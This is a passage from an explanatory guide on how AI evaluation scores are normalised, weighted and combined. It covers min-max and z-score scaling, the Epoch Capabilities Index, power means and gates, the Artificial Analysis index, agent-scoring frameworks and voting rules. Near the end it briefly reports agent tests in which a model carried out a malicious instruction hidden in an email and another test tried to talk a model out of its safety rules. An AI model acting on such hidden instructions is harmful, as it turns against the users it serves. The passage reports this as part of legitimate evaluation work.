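Each of the first four methods produces one number per metric, and with equal weights the composite is the mean of those four numbers. For the fixed ranges, the evaluator divides the percentages by 100, subtracts the incident rate per task from 1, and rescales the trust rating by subtracting 1 and then dividing by 6. The last column below shows how many percentage points of task completion offset one extra incident per 1,000 tasks. System D joins the comparison later.

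| Method (invented data) | A | B | C | D | Points per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | | 0.1 |
| Min-max | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 | | 2.9 |
| Min-max with D | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Z-score | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.13 | | 2.6 |
| Z-score with D | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0.7 |

On fixed ranges, A wins because the incident rate has little effect on the composite score. A system could in principle cause an incident on every task, so the range runs from 0 to 1,000 incidents per 1,000 tasks. The three systems' incident scores of 0.992, 0.999 and 0.998 therefore span only 0.007, while their completion scores span 0.20. A could cause 80 incidents per 1,000 tasks instead of 8 and still win with a composite score of 0.82. If the evaluator instead set the worst end of the range at 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, B would win with 0.77, followed by C with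 0.73 and A with 0.64.

Min-max scaling sets the worst result on each metric to 0 and the best to 1. A has the worst incident rate of the three systems, so it scores 0 on that metric and B ranks first overall.

The stated weights are the same in every row, but the number each method divides by also affects how much a metric counts. If a metric has stated weight w and the method divides it by r, a change of one raw unit moves the composite by w/r. Each raw unit counts less on metrics where the systems differ more.

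A new competitor can therefore change the winner. Suppose System D completes 72% of its tasks, causes 30 incidents per 1,000, gets 71% on temporal reasoning and has a trust rating of 4.5. B beats D on every metric, so D should be irrelevant to a choice between A and B. But D's 30 incidents increase the gap between the highest and lowest incident rates from 7 to 29. A's incident score rises from 0 to 0.76, which raises its mean score from 0.50 to 0.69. B's mean stays at 0.53, so A now wins. Z-scores produce the same reversal, because D also raises the standard deviation. A company that sells A could improve A's ranking by entering another product with a very high incident rate.

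*ScoringBench* (2026), which compares models on tabular data, averages z-scores over many datasets. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd result, but the scores still depend on which models are included. Capping extreme z-scores, as the study of legal reasoning does, reduces the effect of one very bad model but doesn't eliminate it.

Choosing the references in advance prevents the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two models as references, a weaker one that the developers want at least to match and a stronger one that serves as the target. A model that performs outside the range between them can have a scaled score below 0 or above 1. The developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models over time, so they warn that totals are comparable only if they use the same references.

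The choice of references also implicitly weights the metrics. Suppose an older system completed 50% of the tasks with 11 incidents per 1,000, 50% accuracy and a trust rating of 4, while human assistants completed 90% with 1 incident per 1,000, 90% accuracy and a rating of 6. With these as references, B scores 0.70, A 0.65 and C 0.62, and adding D changes none of these scores. But if the older system had caused 31 incidents per 1,000, A would win by 0.77 to 0.70. An evaluator who can choose the references after seeing the results can therefore sometimes determine which system wins.

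Another option is to divide each score by the best one. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, gives the top model on each benchmark 100 and scales the others in proportion. A low-scoring system can't change the other systems' scores, but the method needs a true zero. For example, C's trust rating of 4.4 is 79% of A's 5.6. If the questionnaire had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have given 74%.

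The choice of normalisation method doesn't always affect how models rank. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) tried a different ceiling when normalising one component of its score, and the ranking stayed the same. Evaluators can easily check whether it does by recalculating the ranking with each reasonable method.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The methods based on means and ranges also work badly when systems have taken different tests. A strong model that took only hard tests may look weaker than a weak model that took only easy ones. Latent-trait scales deal with this by estimating how hard each test is. The best-known example in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

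The index uses the latent-trait formula in the table above, which applies the item response curve described earlier to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ECI on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

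Models that have taken several benchmarks link the rest together. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1:

1. Model X takes only the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. Model Z takes both. It scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it 20 points above that benchmark, and 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder.
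3. Model Y takes only the hard one and scores 27%, which puts it 10 points below that benchmark and therefore 10 points above X.

Y comes out ahead of X although its score was lower and they had no test in common.

Real scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each one. The published ECI is the mean of those values, with a 90% credible interval. The estimates use only benchmark scores, and a model needs at least four between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch AI explains on the index's main page that scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence of which model is more capable.

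The equation doesn't fix the units. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's data on leading models, o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so o3 is probably but not certainly ahead.

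The zero point of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so ratios of ECI values mean nothing. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it was 46% higher on the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method. Benchmark scores give a better idea of the gap between the two models. In an older dataset from Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on mock competition mathematics and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they scored 1% and 25%.

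Ho and colleagues point out that, under this method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though models had answered no new questions. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its field. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly addresses this second problem.

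A single latent trait suits a reflective composite, so it would be the wrong tool for the four columns of the invented table.

### Why one axis fails for people and models together

Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. The ECI equation can't produce both results, because the person would need a higher C than the model to be expected to win on the puzzles, and a lower C to be expected to lose on the science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the more general objection that difficulty may work so differently in people and AI that a common scale is wishful thinking.

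An extension of the ECI from September 2026 replaced the single capability with four, and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Its equation can be written as

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each λ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing. Because the abilities add up, a strong one can compensate for a weak one. The developers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

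| Axis | Where the best AI models stood |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because the best models had not taken the main ones |

The result for science partly reflects the tests, which reward broad recall across a field more than the ability to do research.

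This version predicted scores that weren't used to fit it much better than a one-axis version. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the developers ran the estimation several times, they got different sets of axes, so they had to add two assumptions. The first was that experts were at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, with similar rules for other human groups. The second was that each new release in a family of models was likely to be better than the last, unless its scores indicated otherwise.

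With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes. Four of the runs still placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, while fitting the scores equally well. This shifted forecasts of when AI would overtake each group by months to years. The second assumption also presupposes improvement, so the scale is weak evidence that a sparsely tested new model has improved.

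### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. Epoch AI reports that the best models gained 14 points per year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. This is an acceleration only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

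ECI steps are equal in one sense, because a ten-point gain multiplies the odds on a given benchmark (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by the same factor wherever the model starts. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise uses a hypothetical capability score from item response theory as its example of an interval scale.

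The objection is that the equal steps come from the equation and not from the data. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864), so the scores alone don't show which is right. Going from 85% to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but three times as much on the S-shaped curve.

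A deeper problem is that the scale can be relabelled without changing the model's predictions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the psychometrician Frederic Lord's 1975 point that any transformation of a latent trait that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. Suppose we replace every capability C with 2^(C/5) and every difficulty D with 2^(D/5), and rewrite the curve to match. The new model predicts exactly the same scores, but the step from 140 to 150 on the old scale is now 16 times as large as the step from 120 to 130.

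METR's time horizon is roughly such a relabelling. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the horizon, so a straight line in ECI and an exponential curve in hours can describe the same progress. As Fithian notes, the horizon has the advantage of referring to something outside the model, while the ECI gives this up to combine many benchmarks. But hours are not obviously a better unit of capability. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, so if every hour were an equal gain, that one update would be a larger advance than all previous progress in AI.

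Changes in the tests could also affect the trend. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, and many benchmarks of these skills appeared at about the same time as the models. The equation can separate faster progress from tests that distinguish more sharply between models, but only by assuming that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. Ho and colleagues refitted their model to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units in 95% of them. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend, but weaker evidence against a bias shared by the newer benchmarks, because a random selection usually keeps a similar mix of old and new.

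If the curve is right, Epoch AI's reading is defensible as a statement about odds on benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it holds for capability in general. A large gap in ECI is good evidence that one model is more capable than another, but the index can't establish that one advance was twice as big as another.

### Same ranking, different price index

Some uses of a capability scale depend on the distances. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how fast AI prices fell between January 2025 and July 2026 after allowing for better quality. The study relates each model's price per token (a token is a short piece of text) to its capability:

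log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects show how prices changed for a given level of capability. List prices barely changed, but new models offered more capability for a similar price, so the estimated change depends almost entirely on β, the extra price of one unit of capability.

Zhu built the capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones, and six of them looked suspect, because models from different years did better or worse on them than their overall capability predicted. This is what contamination would produce. Leaving out the six hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price index changed much more. These are its yearly falls, in log points, under three ways of handling error in the capability estimates:

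| Treatment of error | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shrink imprecise estimates towards the average of similar models | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Draw values at random from each estimate's uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In the first row, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 59% a year with all ten benchmarks but only 32% without the six. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations either way. The difference came from β, which fell from 1.00 to 0.48 per standard deviation because the distances between models had changed. A buyer who only wants to know which model is best could use either scale, but a statistics office that adjusts prices for quality would get very different answers.

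The third row shows the treatment Zhu planned in advance, and its difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.32 to 0.67). Zhu argues that this treatment understates the link between price and capability, but doesn't know which of the three treatments is correct. The six benchmarks may not be contaminated, since models from different years also differ in other ways. The comparison shows only how much the index depends on those benchmarks.

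## How should scores be weighted and combined?

Once the scores are on a common scale, the evaluator has to choose a rule for combining them and a set of weights. These choices determine how far a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another, and in the invented example they can put any of the three systems first.

### Means, minima, ratios and gates

Most averages belong to one family, the weighted power mean:

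M_p = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

Each x is a score, the weights w add up to 1, and a lower exponent p lets high scores compensate less for low ones. The table shows the results of the main rules for a system that scores 0.9 on one metric and 0.1 on another, with equal weights. A system that scored 0.4 on both would get 0.4 from every mean, so it would rank below the uneven system on the arithmetic mean and above it on the others.

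| Rule | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | Does strength make up for weakness? | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.50 | Yes, at a fixed rate | Interval, with comparable units |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0.30 | Partly, but never for a zero | Ratio; units don't matter |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.18 | Less, and never for a zero | Ratio, with comparable units |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0.10 | No | Ordinal, if a given level means the same on every metric |
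| Ratio, such as accuracy per dollar | – | Yes, in proportion | Ratio |
| Gate of 0.2 on each metric | Fails | Not below the gate | Ordinal; raw units will do |

Changing a metric's units doesn't affect the ranking under a geometric mean, because doubling every system's score on one metric multiplies all the totals by the same factor. Moving the zero can change the ranking. Min-max scaling gives a zero to the worst system on each metric, so in the running example the geometric mean is 0 for A, 0 for C and 0.43 for B. B would win with any positive weights because it is the only system that is never last on a metric. A's accuracy on temporal reasoning is only 2 points below B's, but that alone would reduce A's total to zero.

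With the fixed ranges from the previous section, the geometric mean is 0.83 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.76 for C. A ranks first even by the minimum, with 0.70 against 0.67 and 0.57, because its incident score of 0.992 is not its lowest. Preventing high scores from offsetting low ones does not protect against harm if the scale makes the harm look tiny.

Evaluations often combine accuracy and cost by dividing one by the other. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six agents on 300 business tasks and divided each agent's accuracy by its cost in dollars per task. Reflexion, an agent that repeatedly revises its own work, completed 74.1% of tasks at $5.12 each and scored 14.5. Domain-Tuned, a smaller model trained for this kind of work, completed 70.3% at $0.27 and scored 260. But an agent that completed only 5% of tasks at one cent each would beat both with a score of 500. A buyer would do better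 to subtract the cost from the value of the successes. Reflexion costs $4.85 more per task than Domain-Tuned and succeeds 3.8 percentage points more often, so each extra success costs about $128. On these two measures, Reflexion is the better choice only if a success is worth more than that.

A gate, or pass/fail threshold, avoids trading one metric against another. A buyer who accepts at most 5 incidents per 1,000 tasks rejects system A whatever the weights, and nobody has to decide how many incidents a point of trust is worth. The drawback is that a system with 5.1 incidents fails, while one with 4.9 is treated the same as one with none.

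A gate also needs enough data. In a test of 1,000 tasks, a system with a true rate of 8 incidents per 1,000 would pass about 19% of the time by having 5 or fewer. The buyer could instead require the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate to be below 5 per 1,000. If the three systems did 1,000 tasks each, those limits are about 14 for A, 4.7 for B and 6.3 for C, so only B passes. A gate on the most severe incidents is even harder to apply reliably. A and B each had one serious incident and C had none, so a gate that allowed none would leave only C. But having none in 1,000 tasks shows only that C's rate of serious incidents is probably below 3 per 1,000, which is a poor reason to prefer it to a system that had one.

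### A weight is a rate of exchange

In an arithmetic mean, the weights and scales of two metrics determine how much of one offsets a given amount of the other. A weight alone therefore doesn't measure a metric's importance, although people often choose weights by asking how important each metric is.

With the example's min-max scores, and the other three metrics sharing the remaining weight equally, A leads if safety weighs less than about 22%, and B leads above that. At the crossover, one extra incident per 1,000 tasks offsets about 2.5 percentage points of task completion, or 25 finished tasks per 1,000. The evaluator can ask a buyer directly whether one incident is worse than 25 unfinished tasks. With the fixed ranges, B leads only if safety weighs more than about 90%, but at that crossover an incident offsets a similar amount, about 2.6 points. The two weights therefore express nearly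 the same judgement, although a reader would think the 90% weight puts a much higher priority on safety.

The other weights matter too. C leads if temporal reasoning weighs more than about 31%, with the rest shared equally. And half of A's advantage over B on completion and trust comes from its trust rating, which is doubtful evidence of quality. If the evaluator leaves trust out and weights the other three metrics equally, C wins with 0.62, followed by B with 0.54 and A with 0.33. (Testing a ranking against many sets of weights is a matter for "How should a multi-metric evaluation be designed and reported?")

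### Two disputes over compensation

In a geometric mean, the gain in one score needed to offset a loss in another depends on the scores themselves, which can have surprising results. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. In 2010 the programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of the normalised scores, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health.

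The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected that few users would notice what the switch did to the trade-offs. Today's HDI scores life expectancy L between 20 and 85 years, and income Y between $100 and $75,000 on a logarithmic scale. With those limits, the extra yearly income per person that offsets the loss of one year of life expectancy is

arithmetic mean: Y × ln(750) / 65

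geometric mean: Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

| Country (invented data) | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Income $500, life expectancy 60 | $51 | $20 |
| Income $50,000, life expectancy 80 | $5,100 | $5,200 |

The switch cut the value of a year of life in the poor country by more than half. Income is that country's lowest score, and a geometric mean rises most when the lowest score improves. As Ravallion pointed out, a poor country's HDI could rise with a little economic growth even while its health system was collapsing.

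Researchers at the programme replied that the index measures what people are able to do and be, so nobody should read it as putting a price on life. The logarithm reflects the idea that an extra dollar does less for the rich. That explains the large gap between the two rows, which also existed under the old formula, but not why a year of life in a poor country should count for less than before. Ravallion also argued that a different formula could have limited compensation without this effect.

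In October 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They scored ten abilities, such as mathematics, vision and long-term memory, and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, although GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. The group warned that a system with a high total but no memory would still be badly impaired.

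Fares Fourati, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a formula that accounts for that warning. It averages the power means for every p from −1 to 1, which penalises uneven profiles. GPT-5's score fell to about 24% on this measure.

Fourati's objection is sound when the claim is that a system matches an adult in every domain, since skill at mathematics doesn't help an assistant that forgets its instructions overnight. The size of his penalty is much less convincing. Any power mean with p at or below zero collapses when one score is zero, so half the range of p contributes almost nothing to his score. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, and Fourati's score from 24% to about 48%. A zero on a memory test means that the system failed the items on that test, and one easier item might have doubled Fourati's score.

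### Where weights come from

Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate. They are usually good enough in a reflective composite, but in a formative one they are as much a choice as any other weights. Mehta's CLEAR framework gives a default weight of 20% each to cost, latency (response time), efficacy, assurance (safety and compliance) and reliability. It applies min-max scaling to cost and latency but not to the other three. Among the six agents, the cost score therefore runs from 0 to 1, while efficacy runs only from 0.687 to 0.741.

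With policy adherence as the assurance score, Mehta's published figures give totals of 0.87 for Domain-Tuned and 0.80 for ReAct-GPT-o3. ReAct-GPT-o3 has the second-highest total, although its efficacy and reliability are the lowest of the six agents. Mehta lists it as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agent is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, but Domain-Tuned beats it on every measure in the table.

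Experts may know which failures do the most harm. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) weights ten scores for an agent's work. Preserving the user's instruction and getting correct output from tools count for 15% each, because a failure at either stage spoils everything after it. Security counts for 8%. Such reasoning can support an order of importance, but it doesn't show that a gain of 15 points on one score should make up for a loss of 15 on another. Nag and colleagues call the weights defaults that still need calibration against evidence. Experts also disagree, and an average of their weights may match nobody's view. Asking them for trade-offs in raw units, such as how many finished tasks would make up for one incident, at least ensures that they answer the same question.

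Statistical weights come from the data, for example from each metric's loading on the first principal component. This method requires no judgment about which metrics matter, and it suits an average of similar tests. But it gives more weight to metrics that correlate with one another, so a safety metric unrelated to the rest would get almost no weight, however much people cared about it.

Weights can also reflect precision. Vyas, who publishes a composite of other indices on a personal website, gives the Epoch Capabilities Index a weight of 30% × (1 − the width of a model's confidence interval / the spread of all models' scores). Relying less on a noisy estimate is sensible, but this formula weights the index differently for each model. Suppose two models both score 80 on that index and 60 on everything else, but the second has been tested less, so its confidence interval covers half the spread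 while the first model's covers a tenth. The first model's total is then 65.4 and the second's is 63.0.

The last option is to let users choose the weights. For financial services, Mehta suggests 40% for reliability and 30% for assurance. If the other three share the remaining 30% equally, ReAct-GPT-o3 drops from second place to third. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes indices for six fields, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real tasks. Avoiding hallucinations (made-up answers) gets 15% in the legal and finance indices, 10% in healthcare, 5% in strategy and operations, and nothing in engineering or economics. But frequency is a poor guide to harm. An invented drug dose is probably worse than an invented sales figure, yet avoiding hallucinations has less weight in the healthcare index than in the finance index.

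The people affected by the results should choose the weights for a formative composite. However, this lets a buyer or vendor try different weights until their preferred system wins. The unified framework of Raza and colleagues has a good remedy, which is to prescribe no default weights and require anyone who wants a total score to declare the weights before scoring, record them and justify them for the intended use.

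### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best-known weighted composite in AI is probably the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The firm launched version 5 on October 27, 2026. It has nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Elo rating, rescaled |
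| | AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | 5% | Share of objectives met, or zero |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software projects) | 15% | Rubric score, or zero |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | pass@1 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | pass@1 |
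| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 10% | pass@1 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and 1 − hallucination rate (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | Accuracy |

These units are very different. Artificial Analysis converts the Elo rating with (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, the same as solving another 5% of the research tasks. The two gains are equal only because the firm chose to divide by 2,000. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the value of an Elo point.

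When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or admitted that it doesn't know. The hallucination rate is the share of these failures that are wrong answers. Including it in the composite discourages guessing, and the weights determine how strongly. With accuracy worth 10 points and the hallucination rate worth 5, a model that knows the answers to 40% of the questions and admits ignorance on the rest earns 4 points for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating. If it guesses on the rest instead, it loses all 5 points unless every guess is right, and it would need to guess right 83% of the time to make up the loss through accuracy. A model that declined to answer every question would also get the 5 points.

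Two of the components contain gates. In AutomationBench-AA, a guardrail is a condition that holds at the start of a task and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks one scores zero for the task, however many objectives it met. In FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check, which tests for a fault serious enough to stop a maintainer from merging the change. But each gate applies to a single task or attempt, and the index then averages the results. An agent that broke a guardrail in one out of five tasks would lose at most 1 point of the 100, and a slightly higher physics score could offset that loss.

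When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus 5.5 led three of the nine evaluations, Astra led two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full led one each. A company that wants to automate work across business apps might therefore prefer Gemini 4 Argon, which came first on the test of that work with 78% but was 8 points behind in the index.

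The one-point lead at the top means little. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, which each model attempts three times. Astra's 63% has a standard error of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how closely repeated runs agree, which alone amounts to 0.5 to 0.9 points on the index. Both models took the same tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than this. The leaders are further apart on cost. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Artificial Analysis reports cost beside the index but leaves it out of the total, so buyers can decide for themselves how much a higher score is worth paying for.

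Totals can also hide uneven performance across categories. In Raschka's (2026) breakdown, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A geometric mean of the four scores would be 23.7, so it penalizes moderate unevenness mildly. The penalty becomes severe only when a category score is near zero.

The composition of the index changes often. In version 4.3, from September, the categories were agents (30%), coding (20%), general (30%) and scientific reasoning (20%). Artificial Analysis gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on that version. Version 5 added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, replaced three tests with revised versions, removed three others and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. It also raised the combined weight of tests with private questions or answers, which are harder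 to train on, from 45% to 60%.

The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. That model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. Its gaps to Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science account for about 7 of the 12 points. Much of the change may come from the new tests, so the two totals don't show that open models suddenly fell behind. Version 5.0.1 followed in November with the same weighting and corrected grading for the physics problems. It was the ninth numbered version of 2026, so an index score is hard to interpret without its version number.

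None of the nine evaluations tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a separate index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

Giving refusal extra weight breaks the earlier three-way tie at 77.5% between the invented systems. In an arithmetic mean, any weight above 50% on refusal ranks C, the strictest of the three, first. The exact weight matters because above about 70%, a system that refused everything would beat A, the most permissive.

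### Agent frameworks that add, cap or veto

CLEAR combines its metrics in a weighted sum, so low cost can make up for an unauthorised disclosure of data, even though Mehta writes that one such disclosure can invalidate an otherwise perfect performance. He also says that mission-critical work needs an agent that succeeds eight times in a row at least 80% of the time. Used as a pass/fail requirement, that rule would have rejected all six agents, since the best managed 72.8%, but the weighted sum still ranks one of them first.

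AgentAudit scores each task with a weighted sum of metrics. Security has a weight of 8%, so an otherwise perfect agent that failed it completely would still get 92 points out of 100. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total at 30 if security, execution integrity (how closely the agent follows the expected course of action) or faithfulness to the tools' output scores below 30. The cap prevents high scores on other metrics from compensating for such a failure within a task, but high scores on other tasks can still compensate for it when the results are averaged. They tested five models on nine tasks, and GPT-5 hit the cap on two of them, an email with hidden malicious instructions and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. It still had the second-highest average, 80.6, because it scored 90 to 99 on the other seven.

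A cap also depends on the scores that trigger it. On the email task, AgentAudit's separate behaviour classification labelled Claude Sonnet 5 as understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out, and GPT-5 as staying safe only because it failed to understand the task. Yet Claude scored 91 and GPT-5 scored 30. At least one of these classifications or scores must be wrong or badly defined. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, and each model attempted each task only once, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models.

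Raza and colleagues prefer a profile of scores to a single total. Their framework rates a system from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) on each of eight dimensions, and three vetoes override the usual ratings. One is the limit on unsafe actions described earlier. Another caps the oversight score at 1 if the system asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions. Under the third, the evaluator discards a benchmark's result if contamination reaches 40%.

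The vetoes on unsafe actions and oversight lower the score on only one dimension, so, as with AgentAudit's cap, high scores elsewhere can offset the failure if someone later computes a total. A system with 0 for safety and 4 for everything else would average 3.5, between good and excellent, though averaging is dubious because the bands are ordinal. Raza and colleagues flag such a system as unsuitable for deployment under the conditions tested, and that flag has to take precedence over the total. For a gate to protect people, evaluators should apply it to the system's results over the whole test before computing the composite, and give no total if the system fails.

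## Can ranking by votes avoid choosing weights?

Because people disagree about weights, some researchers suggest running an evaluation like an election. Each metric counts as one voter, and its ballot is its ranking of the systems from best to worst. The rules for combining ballots come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. These are the ballots in the running example:

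| Metric (invented data) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | A | B | C |
| Incidents | B | C | A |
| Temporal reasoning | C | B | A |
| Trust | A | B | C |

The main attraction of ranking by votes is that rankings have no units. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vote'n'Rank* that very different criteria can be combined without first finding a common scale.

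### Three ways to count the votes

Under pairwise majority, system X beats system Y if X ranks higher on more metrics. B beats C by three metrics to one, and A ties with both, two metrics to two.

The Borda count gives a system no points for coming last on a metric, one point for coming second to last, and so on. B gets 5 points, A gets 4 and C gets 3. Averaging the ranks gives the same order, with B at 1.75, A at 2.0 and C at 2.25.

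Mean win rate is the share of all comparisons, across every metric and opponent, that a system wins. With m systems and no ties,

mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1)

which is 62.5% for B, 50% for A and 37.5% for C. It always produces the same order as the Borda count if there are no ties. According to Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, mean win rate is widely used in benchmarking, and MTEB, a benchmark for models that support text search, uses the Borda count.

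Adding System D, which reversed the min-max ranking, doesn't change the order of the other three by average rank, but adding a different system can. Suppose A's maker enters System E, a slightly worse version of A that completes 85% of its tasks, causes 9 incidents per 1,000, gets 65% on temporal reasoning and has a trust rating of 5.3. A beats E on every metric, so A's average rank stays at 2.0. E comes between A and B on completion and trust, which pushes B from second place to third on both. B's average rank worsens to 2.25, and A now wins. Adding E doesn't affect the pairwise majority result between A and B, because they tie regardless of which other systems are included.

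### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every fault of this kind. For a benchmark, his conditions are:

- Any ballots: the rule works whatever rankings the metrics produce.
- A proper ranking: the result orders all the systems from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
- Unanimity: if X ranks above Y on every metric, X ranks above Y overall.
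- Independence: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each metric ranks those two, and not on any other system.
- No dictator: no single metric settles every comparison regardless of the rest.

With three or more systems, no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda count fails independence, as the System E example showed, and pairwise majority doesn't always produce a proper ranking.

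A case the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 shows why the conditions clash. Suppose metric 1 ranks the systems A, B, C, metric 2 ranks them B, C, A, and metric 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three metrics put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting produces a cycle. To produce a ranking without a cycle, a rule has to overrule two metrics on at least one pair. If it puts A above C, as only metric 1 does, independence requires it to do the same whenever the metrics split that way on A and C.

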